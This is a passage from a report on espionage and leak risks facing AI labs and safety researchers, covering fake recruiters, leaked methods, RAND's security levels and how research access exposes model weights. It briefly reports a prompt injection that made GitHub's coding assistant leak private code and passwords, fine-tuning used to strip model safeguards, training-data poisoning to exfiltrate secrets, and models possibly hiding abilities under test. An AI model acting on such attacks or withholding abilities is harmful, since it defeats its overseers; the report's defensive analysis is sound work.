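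An earlier campaign looks more like an attempt to steal technology. In May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group wrote to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. The attackers posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool and attached a file containing malware, as Axios reported in *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*. Both campaigns targeted a few well-chosen people, so a small research group can't assume it is too obscure to attract attention.

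### Consulting work and job adverts

The June warning came from the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They released it on 3 June (MI5, *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin*, 2026), and The Record describes it as the first joint bulletin of its kind. The agencies say that Chinese military intelligence uses job sites and professional networks such as LinkedIn to find people with access to sensitive information.

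Recruiters used to contact their targets directly, but they increasingly post adverts for foreign policy or defence analysts and wait for applications. This saves them a lot of work, since each applicant sends a CV that they can rank by likely access to secrets. A virtual interview may follow, then a trial report, and then a message that the client needs more privileged information. The writer receives from a few hundred to several thousand dollars for each report, often from the account of somebody they have never met.

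The American edition, the FBI's *Safeguarding OUR SECRETS*, names academics and think tank employees among the people at risk, because they may have indirect access to government information. It does not mention AI researchers. The agencies say they have identified people who did such work and that some faced prosecution or lost their jobs, but they give no numbers. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated".

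In one publicly documented attempt, a person claiming to work for Nimbus Hub Strategic Consulting, a firm supposedly based in Hong Kong, offered $10,000 to a staff member of the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party. The offer concerned American policy on China, trade and Venezuela. The staffer told his supervisors, and the committee let him keep talking to the person so it could study the technique. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the case in *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026). Its researchers had already found the firm's website in November 2025, in a network of more than 100 suspicious domains.

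In February 2026 OpenAI linked Nimbus Hub to operations tied to Chinese intelligence. It found that the people involved had used ChatGPT to write a "social-engineering playbook" for quickly producing flattering personal messages. Spelling mistakes, which the Canadian government still lists among the signs of a false recruiter, are now a less reliable sign because recruiters can use chatbots to avoid them. The government's other signs, such as an "expert" post that requires little experience or higher pay for "non-public information", should stay useful for longer.

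Academics have also recruited sources for intelligence services. A doctoral student has an obvious pretext for asking experts a lot of questions. Dickson Yeo, a former PhD student in Singapore, used consulting and networking platforms to find American sources for Chinese intelligence. He pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020.

The head of MI5 said in 2023 that suspected Chinese operatives had approached up to 20,000 people in Britain online. Sending messages takes little effort, and the figure doesn't measure how many people answered or gave anything away. The method seems a very plausible threat to safety researchers, because writing a short paid report for an unfamiliar client is normal professional work and someone between fellowships probably needs the money.

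### Strangers at conferences and in gyms

Spies can approach researchers more easily at conferences, where strangers are expected to ask each other about work. A spy can dispute a result or offer a small secret of their own, then let the researcher talk. Because this resembles a good conversation about research, the researcher may never realise that the spy was seeking information.

That also makes it hard to document. No public case shows an intelligence officer obtaining AI research this way at a conference, although RAND's experts considered careless talk a serious risk. In a related case in 2023, undercover agents posed as buyers at a conference in Las Vegas to catch Klaus Pflugbeil, who tried to sell them Tesla trade secrets for $15 million, according to Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*. A court later sentenced him to two years in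 prison. The agents' success in getting close to him suggests that a false identity can hold up well enough at such an event.

On 2 December 2026 The New York Times reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given their staff new advice during the year. It ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to a summary by the news agency IANS, *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Some companies had discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. Avoiding strangers would be difficult for young safety researchers, who go to these events mostly to meet people they don't know.

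The Times found that AI companies faced threats from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. It drew on court records and more than 20 interviews with company employees, security experts and former law enforcement officials. A researcher who is wary only of Chinese contacts would overlook several possible buyers. However, the public evidence about Russia and the Gulf states is much thinner than the evidence about China. For example, the Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI has not been charged with acting for a government. He has pleaded not guilty and was released on a $1 million bond.

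An engineer in Google's AI division gave the Times the clearest account of a possible romantic approach. A woman began talking to him at a New York gym earlier in the year. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He felt something was off and reported her to Google's security team, which eventually told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the Times. The security team's evidence is not public, and there is no sign that the woman learned anything.

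A member of that team estimated that suspected honey traps, or romantic approaches for intelligence purposes, had nearly doubled over the past year. IANS gives no starting number, so the increase could be two cases or 50. Greater awareness could also explain some of the rise. OpenAI's counterintelligence training now covers such approaches, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), and employees who have taken it will presumably report more odd encounters.

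The most famous allegation is that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had an affair with a business executive whom American officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", and Huang told congressional leaders that he did not believe she was a spy. Ynetnews also quotes an unnamed source who considers it "very common" for spies to marry their targets, but that claim deserves little weight because no figures or documents support it.

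A state service could approach a safety researcher romantically, but this takes weeks or months of a trained person's time. If a fake job advert could get the same material, the service would probably try that first.

### Planted job candidates

To place a candidate in an organisation, a service can send its own agent through the ordinary hiring process or support a promising applicant in return for later help. No such case at an AI company appears to be public.

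Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he was 90% sure that Chinese spies were working at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an October 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi. His experience inside Anthropic gives the claim some weight, but it is a personal estimate that does not identify a spy or distinguish planted candidates from employees recruited later.

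Coxon could be right about the companies even though suspicion of any particular colleague would almost always be wrong. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and each independently has a 1 in 2,200 chance of being a spy. The chance that the company has at least one spy is then 1 − (1 − 1/2,200)^5,000, or about 90%. At the same rate, a fellowship cohort of 120 people would have about a 5% chance of including one. The rate is invented, and a service might concentrate on fellowships because their graduates often go on to the companies, which would raise the chance for a cohort.

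Fellowships have some appeal for a patient intelligence service because an agent could spend a few months making friends and collecting references, then apply to an AI company as a known member of the field. This is an inference from how careers in AI safety work, and nobody has publicly documented an attempt.

### Pressure on students and their families

Some people who pass on information may be acting out of fear. In May 2025 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged in *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* that the Chinese state was running a "widespread intelligence-gathering campaign" at Stanford University. The article draws on more than a dozen interviews with professors, students and outside experts, most of them anonymous.

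The investigation opens with someone who used the false identity "Charles Chen" on social media to pose as a Stanford student and contact several real ones, nearly all of them women who studied subjects related to China. He first asked one student, whom the paper calls Anna, about networking, but his messages became more personal. He offered to pay for a trip to Beijing, sent screenshots of a bank balance to prove he could afford it, and mentioned details about her life that she had never told him. He also urged her to use only the Chinese version of the messaging app WeChat. Anna went to the authorities, who found that he had no connection to Stanford. Experts who helped her thought he was probably an agent of China's Ministry of State Security.

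The wider allegations concern Chinese students. According to the Review's sources, some have "handlers" who expect to hear about research at Stanford, particularly in AI and robotics, including methods, software and how laboratories organise their work. Much of this would count as algorithmic secrets, as this report uses the term, if an AI company owned it.

Money and family can both give a state leverage over researchers. The China Scholarship Council, a state body, funds an estimated 15% of Chinese students at American universities. Anonymous experts told the Review that the council requires recipients to send regular reports on their research to Chinese diplomatic missions. Radio Free Asia has reported that recipients had to sign loyalty pledges, and that relatives often acted as guarantors who would pay a penalty if the student broke the pledge. Matthew Turpin, a former China director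 at the US National Security Council, told the Review that police in China had called in parents and other relatives to encourage students abroad to hand over information.

Stanford replied that it was looking into the reports and had contacted federal law enforcement. Its *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) acknowledged threats from the Chinese Communist Party to all research universities. The university asked people to distinguish those threats from the Chinese and Chinese-American students and staff who come to learn and contribute. It neither confirmed nor denied any specific allegation.

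Outside critics went further. Rosie Levine, director of the US-China Education Trust, a nonprofit that supports academic exchanges, objected that the Review relied heavily on anonymous sources and anecdotes. She feared this would bring suspicion on all Chinese students because of where they came from, according to The Star's *Chinese spies at Stanford?* (2025). Another critic in the article argued that chasing students distracts investigators from larger targets, such as Su Bin, a businessman who pleaded guilty in 2016 to hacking American military contractors.

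Levine's criticism is strongest on scale. One anonymous expert told the Review that a "select number" of Stanford's roughly 1,129 Chinese students were reporting to the Party, while an anonymous student said that "many" had handlers. Neither gave a figure. The Review also argues that Chinese law leaves students no choice but to cooperate, yet one of its experts says that some hand over only the bare minimum. The one court case it names is also weak evidence. Prosecutors charged the researcher Chen Song in 2020 with lying about ties to the Chinese military to obtain a visa, not with espionage, and dropped the case in 2021.

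The evidence for the method itself is better. Turpin speaks under his own name, and researchers at Georgetown University have seen translated scholarship agreements that tie students to research goals set by the state. Some students probably face real pressure, but there is no good estimate of how many.

None of the people in the investigation is identified as an AI safety researcher. Governments could still use the method in that field, because its fellowships accept people from many countries and any government can pressure relatives who live within its borders. A fellow pressured this way would be a victim as well as a risk, and would need somebody to confide in. The Review says that Stanford and investigators usually deal with such cases by quietly cancelling visas. If that is true, a frightened student has a strong reason not to tell anyone.

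### The disbanded strike force

The U.S. Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in early 2023 to address technology theft, and it had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people who spoke to The New York Times. A White House official responded that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American research.

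Some of those actions are public. In June 2026 President Trump told agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including by vetting staff. In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not keeping pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to prevent foreign states, criminals and others from misusing advanced AI. It is too early to know whether the task force will replace the strike force's work.

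Losing the strike force probably weakens the punishment of theft more than the prevention of approaches. Prosecutors need evidence of a crime and a suspect they can arrest, and a flattering email from a fake consultancy provides neither. Prevention depends much more on whether people report odd contacts and whether someone competent reviews the reports.

Defence contractors already have a system for reporting suspicious contacts. In the 2025 fiscal year, American contractors and universities with security clearance sent more than 22,000 reports to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which identified about 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology. If those incidents all came from the reports, about one report in eight led to an identified incident, compared with one in twelve the previous year, when there were about 32,000 reports and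 2,700 incidents. Most strange emails are therefore probably harmless, but an agency that receives thousands of them can spot a recurring name or web address that a researcher would miss by deleting a single message.

AI companies are building their own defences. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The nonprofits and fellowships around the companies have far less money for this. The Five Eyes agencies advise anyone who suspects an approach to contact their institution's security office, but an independent researcher has no such office, and a nonprofit with a dozen staff probably doesn't either. The FBI and the Canadian intelligence service take reports directly from the public. A fellowship could include these agencies' phone numbers in its welcome pack and name a staff member whom fellows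 can tell about a strange offer without getting into trouble.

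## How algorithmic secrets leak through papers, drafts and job changes

A researcher can leak an algorithmic secret to a rival by putting it in a paper, mentioning it in a draft for friends or taking it to a new job. This can happen without a fake recruiter, a false colleague or a copied file, and the researcher may not realise that the idea was secret.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic secrets by six properties: size, access, medium, observability, transferability and shelf life. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) illustrates these properties well, although its basic idea was never secret. Researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) how it had used the method on GPT-3.

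Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is simple enough to explain in a casual conversation. People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, or learned numbers, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI used RLHF on the full-size model, people preferred the new model's answers to the original's about 85% of the time.

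A valuable secret can be small, and RAND saw no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants said that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Access means how many people need the secret for their work. For RLHF, that would include researchers, engineers and probably whoever instructs the human raters. The medium is where the secret exists. It may be in code, a slide, a chat thread and several people's memories at once, so locking down the code doesn't stop people from sharing what they remember.

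Outsiders can sometimes work out a technique from the finished product, which RAND calls observability. Users of an RLHF-trained model could tell that it followed instructions better, but not how the company had trained it. RLHF is also highly transferable because it works on almost any language model.

A secret's shelf life is how long it stays valuable before others discover it or something better replaces it. Publication may not end it at once, because a paper leaves out much of the practical know-how. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an AI Alignment Forum post, argued that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF. According to the commenter, the only other company focused on making models more powerful that had built its own system for the method by then was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. This is one person's view, and the post itself argues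 that RLHF mattered little to companies' income. If the commenter is right, the know-how spread faster through a job change than through the papers.

RLHF came out of safety research and also made models much easier to sell. An outside safety researcher could likewise know something of great commercial value but think of it only as a safety result.

### Twenty experts and 44 ways in

RAND published its study on 20 July 2026, more than a year after the workshop. The 20 experts had first filled in worksheets with yes-or-no ratings of which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. The researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale, then compared the scores for attack and defence to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

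The result is a catalogue of 44 "attack vectors", or ways to obtain a secret. RAND took 38 of them from its earlier study of model weights and added six for algorithmic secrets. Five of the new ones need only talk or a line of sight:

- elicitation in conversation
- learning from former employees
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder

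In the sixth, more unusual case, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries in which testers captured sensitive information by reading over people's shoulders in 91% of attempts. Almost half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. RAND lists coworking spaces, where much of the safety field works, among the places where this is a particular risk.

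A panel like this is good at finding routes that a company has overlooked, but it can't show how often people use them. The panel also leaned heavily towards security. RAND lists four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The intelligence specialists may well rate spying highly as a threat, and a panel with one AI researcher is poorly placed to judge how a restriction would affect research.

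The panel was also small. Even if RAND had picked 20 experts at random, a 14 to 6 vote could reflect anywhere from about 48% to 85% support among experts in general. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix does not contain them, so outsiders cannot check how close any vote was. The panel's rating of human intelligence as the top concern is easier to trust than most of its other ratings because the experts overwhelmingly agreed on it and the accused in the best-known AI theft cases were insiders.

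### What a leak is worth

Suppose a rival learns a technique that halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. One way to value the leak is by how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same gain. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, that would take 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months. The technique is worth about 7.6 months at threefold growth but about 4.6 months at sixfold growth, because the rest of the field makes up the difference sooner.

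Both rates have some support. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that computing needs halve every 8.4 months, or fall about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a faster rate of about sixfold a year, near the fast end of that interval.

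These figures assume that the recipient can use the technique fully and would not have found it alone, but neither assumption is likely to be quite true. A less skilled team might get a 1.5-fold gain instead of a twofold one, and it might have had a 50% chance of discovering the technique before its next big training run, in which case the leak would have made no difference. These invented numbers illustrate how quickly the value of a leak falls.

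| Assumption | Threefold growth | Sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient gets the full twofold gain | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Recipient gets only a 1.5-fold gain | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |
| As above, with an even chance of finding it alone | 2.2 months | 1.4 months |

A recipient without chips gets no direct benefit at all.

Progress is also more uneven than averages show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers published both advances. If future progress is equally uneven, most leaks will be worth much less than the table suggests, but a rare leak could be worth years of progress.

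The same study found that the gains depend on scale. For a training run about a million times smaller than a large one of 2023, ten years of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold improvement, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold for the period. A thief with very little hardware may therefore gain almost nothing from a famous technique.

According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), training compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance differences among the most capable models. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others for the same result. A stolen method might therefore help a modest company that wants a decent model more than a large company that wants the best one, though few serious buyers are that small. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so the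 80 to 90% figure depends on outside estimates and could understate the role of secrets.

RAND cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what good methods can do for a company short of chips. In 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek's models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The reported cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Such a company has the engineers to exploit a leaked technique quickly, but they also have a good chance of discovering it themselves.

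Techniques applied after the main training run, such as RLHF, take little compute. A small team can use them to improve a model that anyone can download, so a shortage of chips does much less to keep a leaked technique from being used. Outside safety researchers do a lot of their work at this stage. They may rarely hear how a company trains its largest models, but what they do hear could be unusually easy to use.

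### Papers, drafts and grant applications

Papers are the most visible way for secrets to leak and probably the easiest to control, since someone has to decide to publish each one. Companies have become much more careful about what they publish. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that nearly everything had been public until a couple of years earlier, but the leading companies had since stopped publishing their advances.

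Drafts are harder to control because they circulate before anyone has made that decision. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list conference drafts, paper submissions and grant applications among the less secure copies where secrets may remain. Each has readers outside the company. A reviewer may work for a competitor, and a funder may pass an application to several advisers. In the earlier example, ten other people could open Mara's draft before she submitted it anywhere.

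Some sharing is deliberate. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The Anthropic report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of AI research ability, and METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had shaped its own conclusions. Readers learn that this evidence exists but don't see it. METR's staff have seen some of it, so keeping it secret depends partly on METR's security.

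An informal draft has none of these arrangements. The author decides what is sensitive, often in a hurry, and the company may disagree later.

### The forum that a hacker read

In early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to two people who spoke anonymously to The New York Times (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, The Star, 2024).

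Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not report it to the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government. The public learned of it about 15 months later.

The breach is one of the few documented thefts in which the hacker stole conversations. It is not publicly known which techniques the hacker read about, or whether anybody used them. Even so, a forum where colleagues explain new ideas to one another may be more useful to a thief than the code, because it includes the explanations.

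The executives' reasoning also seems weak for this kind of secret. A private individual can pass a few paragraphs to a government or a competitor as easily as a spy can. A rule that only requires companies to disclose thefts of customer data will miss nearly every theft of research.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that he was one of two researchers fired over alleged leaks. He gave his own account in a long Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

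By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that OpenAI would need in future. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he says was entirely normal at the company then. He first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still linked to internal slides, but the link did not work for outsiders. When he pressed the company to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028.

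That line was hardly a secret, if he describes it correctly. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that, some months before he shared the document, OpenAI had publicly given itself four years to solve alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend.

Aschenbrenner believes OpenAI had another reason for firing him. He had written an internal memo that called the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". After a major security incident, apparently the forum breach, he sent the memo to a couple of board members and received a formal warning. He says the company told him explicitly that this warning was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

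OpenAI denies this. According to The Star, a spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his security concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. He says the company also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation because he did not at first remember who had received the document. He replied that the document was more than six months old and had taken him a day to write.

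Neither side has published the document, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. His account is much more detailed, but he had an obvious interest in how it sounded. OpenAI's denial covers the memo but not whether a planning date was really the most sensitive detail in the draft.

Aschenbrenner's case is weak evidence that drafts leak algorithmic secrets, since nobody has publicly alleged that his document contained a technique. It is more useful as evidence about the rules, because he relied on what colleagues usually did and the company applied a stricter standard afterwards. A researcher who has watched this happen may stop sending drafts to outsiders, including harmless ones. Or they may explain the same idea over lunch, which would be worse for security because OpenAI found the document by searching his digital files, and a conversation leaves no file to search.

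### What people take with them when they leave

Departing employees still remember their employer's methods after they return their laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former staff may not even recognise this knowledge as proprietary. An engineer who always sets up training runs in a certain way may regard this as ordinary skill and do the same at their next job.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares AI companies with quantitative trading firms, where an employee could supposedly destroy the firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. He argues that these firms' success proves such secrets can be protected. But trading firms often make departing staff wait months before joining a rival, and California law largely prevents AI companies from doing the same.

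Confidentiality agreements are the usual substitute, and they can silence criticism as well as protect secrets. Aschenbrenner told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed an agreement when he left, and that he refused. He quite possibly could not have given the interview if he had signed.

Departures became a public issue for the safety field in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and in October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. People who leave on principle seem unlikely to sell a training method to a competitor. They may be more likely to reveal one by accident, because they can't warn convincingly about a dangerous technique without disclosing something about it. Many would presumably move to nonprofits and universities, which have much weaker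 security than the companies they left.

A researcher's knowledge of a lab's methods loses value after they leave. Someone who left six months ago has missed the newest methods, but could still teach a rival that is a year behind about six months' worth of progress.

### Five levels of protection

RAND proposes five security levels for algorithmic secrets, one for each category of attacker operational capacity. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it, and a company would add these to the protections it already needs for model weights. The last column gives a rough judgment of how much each level would interfere with research.

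| Level | Attacker it should likely stop | Examples of new measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, confidentiality agreements that cover algorithmic secrets | Hardly any |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures, security training | Slight |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, staff screening, behaviour monitoring, no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
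| 4 | Most standard state operations | Publication review, travel approval, remote work only from approved offices | Severe |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | Isolated buildings, security clearances, no remote work on secrets | Close to that of a secret military project |

RAND makes only a cautious claim for level 5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations.

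The main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that people see only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how her choices affect another team's secret training recipe.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1 the systems are more secure, but she can still open the other team's files. At level 2 she asks her manager, and the other team sends a summary that answers her question. This takes a little longer, but an attacker who breaks into her account no longer gets the recipe.

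Level 3 makes the habit a formal system. Each team's secrets have a codeword, Chen signs an agreement for her own compartment, and the summary moves through a channel that records every transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify her if the copy leaked. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe, and staff carry the summary between buildings on a storage device while two people watch.

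Compartments limit what a single spy or careless talker can give away, which makes them more useful here than a better firewall. But a company's internal AI assistant may have access to the whole codebase and show a programmer something from a compartment they can't enter. In 2025 researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's coding assistant reveal source code and passwords from private projects. RAND's level 4 bans outside assistants for sensitive work, which seriously handicaps programmers who use them all day.

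For people like Mara, the restrictions begin earlier than the table suggests. At level 2, her mentor should already stop mentioning unreleased models in the margin of her draft. At level 3, she would need a company laptop to work on anything secret, and probably a background check. Level 4 would affect most of the field's customs. Company staff could not work on secrets from a shared office, might need permission to attend a conference abroad, and would have to submit papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive subjects for review. Those with the most sensitive access would also have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Level 5 would limit some secrets to people with one country's security clearance, which would exclude most foreign fellows, and staff might have to live on site.

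A company could keep its training recipe at level 4 and still let outsiders study a released model freely. But safety research often needs to combine information that compartments separate, such as how a company trained a model and why the model later misbehaved. RAND acknowledges the same problem for AI research in general.

At level 2, companies should let staff report security concerns without fear of retaliation, which should make research more open. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI failed to do this while trying to stop leaks.

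### Is the slowdown worth it?

RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed over the expensive measures, partly along professional lines. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states.

The argument about productivity was more unusual because both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it would greatly disrupt work. They disagreed about whether protecting a given company's secrets was worth the disruption. The twenty experts could not have settled this, because RAND did not try to measure how much harm the theft of any particular secret would do.

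In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown may hurt one company competing with others, but that the United States would gain if every company accepted it. He thinks it is better to keep an advantage while moving at 90% of the speed than to move at full speed and have everything stolen.

This is true if the alternative is losing everything, but with smaller losses it depends on the numbers. Suppose a company develops 12 months' worth of new methods in a year, and a rival gains only what leaks. Measures that stop every leak but slow the company's work by 10% leave it with an advantage of 10.8 months. Without them, its advantage is larger as long as less than 10% of its methods leak. If the measures stop only half the leaks, that threshold rises to about 18%.

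No reliable public estimate of the real share exists. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed and no such leak appears to be public, but a successful one might well have stayed hidden. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by planting slightly altered versions of their methods and checking whether they appear elsewhere, a measure RAND recommends at security level 4.

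They can't wait indefinitely for the answer, because level 5 calls for isolated buildings and cleared staff, which may take years to arrange. Need-to-know sharing requires little by comparison, and a research team could start it this week.

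## How research access could expose model weights

Stealing model weights requires copying a very large file, because nobody could memorise them or pass them on in conversation. The risk from an outside researcher therefore depends mostly on what the company lets them run and how much data they can take away. Some safety research requires examining the model's internals, but companies can allow that without handing over a copy of the weights.

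### From a chat window to a locked room

Mara, the hypothetical fellow, wants to know whether models withhold dangerous knowledge when they detect signs that they are being tested. How well she can answer that depends on her access to the models.

With ordinary prompting, a researcher types questions and reads answers, as any customer can. She can ask the same question with and without hints of a test and compare the replies. Some interfaces also return the probability of each word, which helps her spot small shifts. But when a model answers that it doesn't know something, she often can't tell from the reply alone whether the knowledge is hidden or missing.

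A company can also offer testers a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual safety filters, so that refusals don't stop them from measuring what the model can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic used one in a trial of how much its Claude Mythos Preview model helped people with virology. Testers may also learn about a model early, since Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it.

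Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Mara uploads the examples, the company adjusts the model on its own servers, and she tests the result. If training on one set of questions makes the model correctly answer others to which it had responded "I don't know", she has good evidence that it was withholding answers. She never receives the weights, but she may end up with access to a model that has lost its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that removed a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning service. Another team did the same to an open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing.

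White-box access lets a researcher study the model's internal workings. Mara could look for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model detects a test, suppress it and see whether the answers change. That would probably be her best evidence. White-box access is also the first kind of access that exposes the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that popular software for this kind of research gives its users full access to them, and anyone who can run any code on the machine can write a few lines that copy the file.

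Finally, the company could invite her to work in a locked room on its premises, on a computer with no outside connection. It could let her run almost any experiment there, because she couldn't take the data home. But she would pass whiteboards and hear people talking on her way to the room, so her visit might put algorithmic secrets at more risk than weights.

| Access | What the researcher sees | What they could copy | A safety question it helps answer |
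|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | Answers, sometimes word probabilities | Answers, for training another model | Does the model behave differently under test? |
| Prompting without safeguards | Answers the public version would refuse | Dangerous answers, unpublished findings | What could the model do in the wrong hands? |
| Fine-tuning service | Behaviour after extra training | Answers from the altered model | Can training bring out hidden abilities? |
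| Remote white-box tools | Internal activity, sometimes the weights | Internal data, or the weights if the tools are careless | Does the model know something it denies? |
| Work on company premises | Potentially everything, including staff's work | Ideas from memory, or weights if a device gets in | How did training produce a behaviour? |

### A terabyte and a page

The size of a model's weights file affects how long it takes to steal. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, so the file is one terabyte. A connection of 100 megabits per second would transfer it in about 22 hours. If the company let only one gigabyte leave each day, the transfer would take 1,000 days.

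An algorithmic secret may fit on one page, or about 3,000 bytes of text. No workable limit on data transfers would stop it from getting out, since a gigabyte holds more than 300,000 such pages.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte, though. RAND warns that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only half a byte. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities.

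| What leaves (illustrative) | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 1,000 days |
| Weights at half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 500 days |
| A quarter of the half-byte version | 125 gigabytes | 3 hours | 125 days |
| One page describing a method | 3 kilobytes | Immediately | Immediately |

RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its file. In this example, that would leave 100 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) is about this problem. If compression improves, a limit that was once strict enough can become too loose.

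A hundred days is enough time to detect a theft, but only if someone is monitoring for it. Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's uploads.

### Two leaks and no confirmed theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. But many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

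RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

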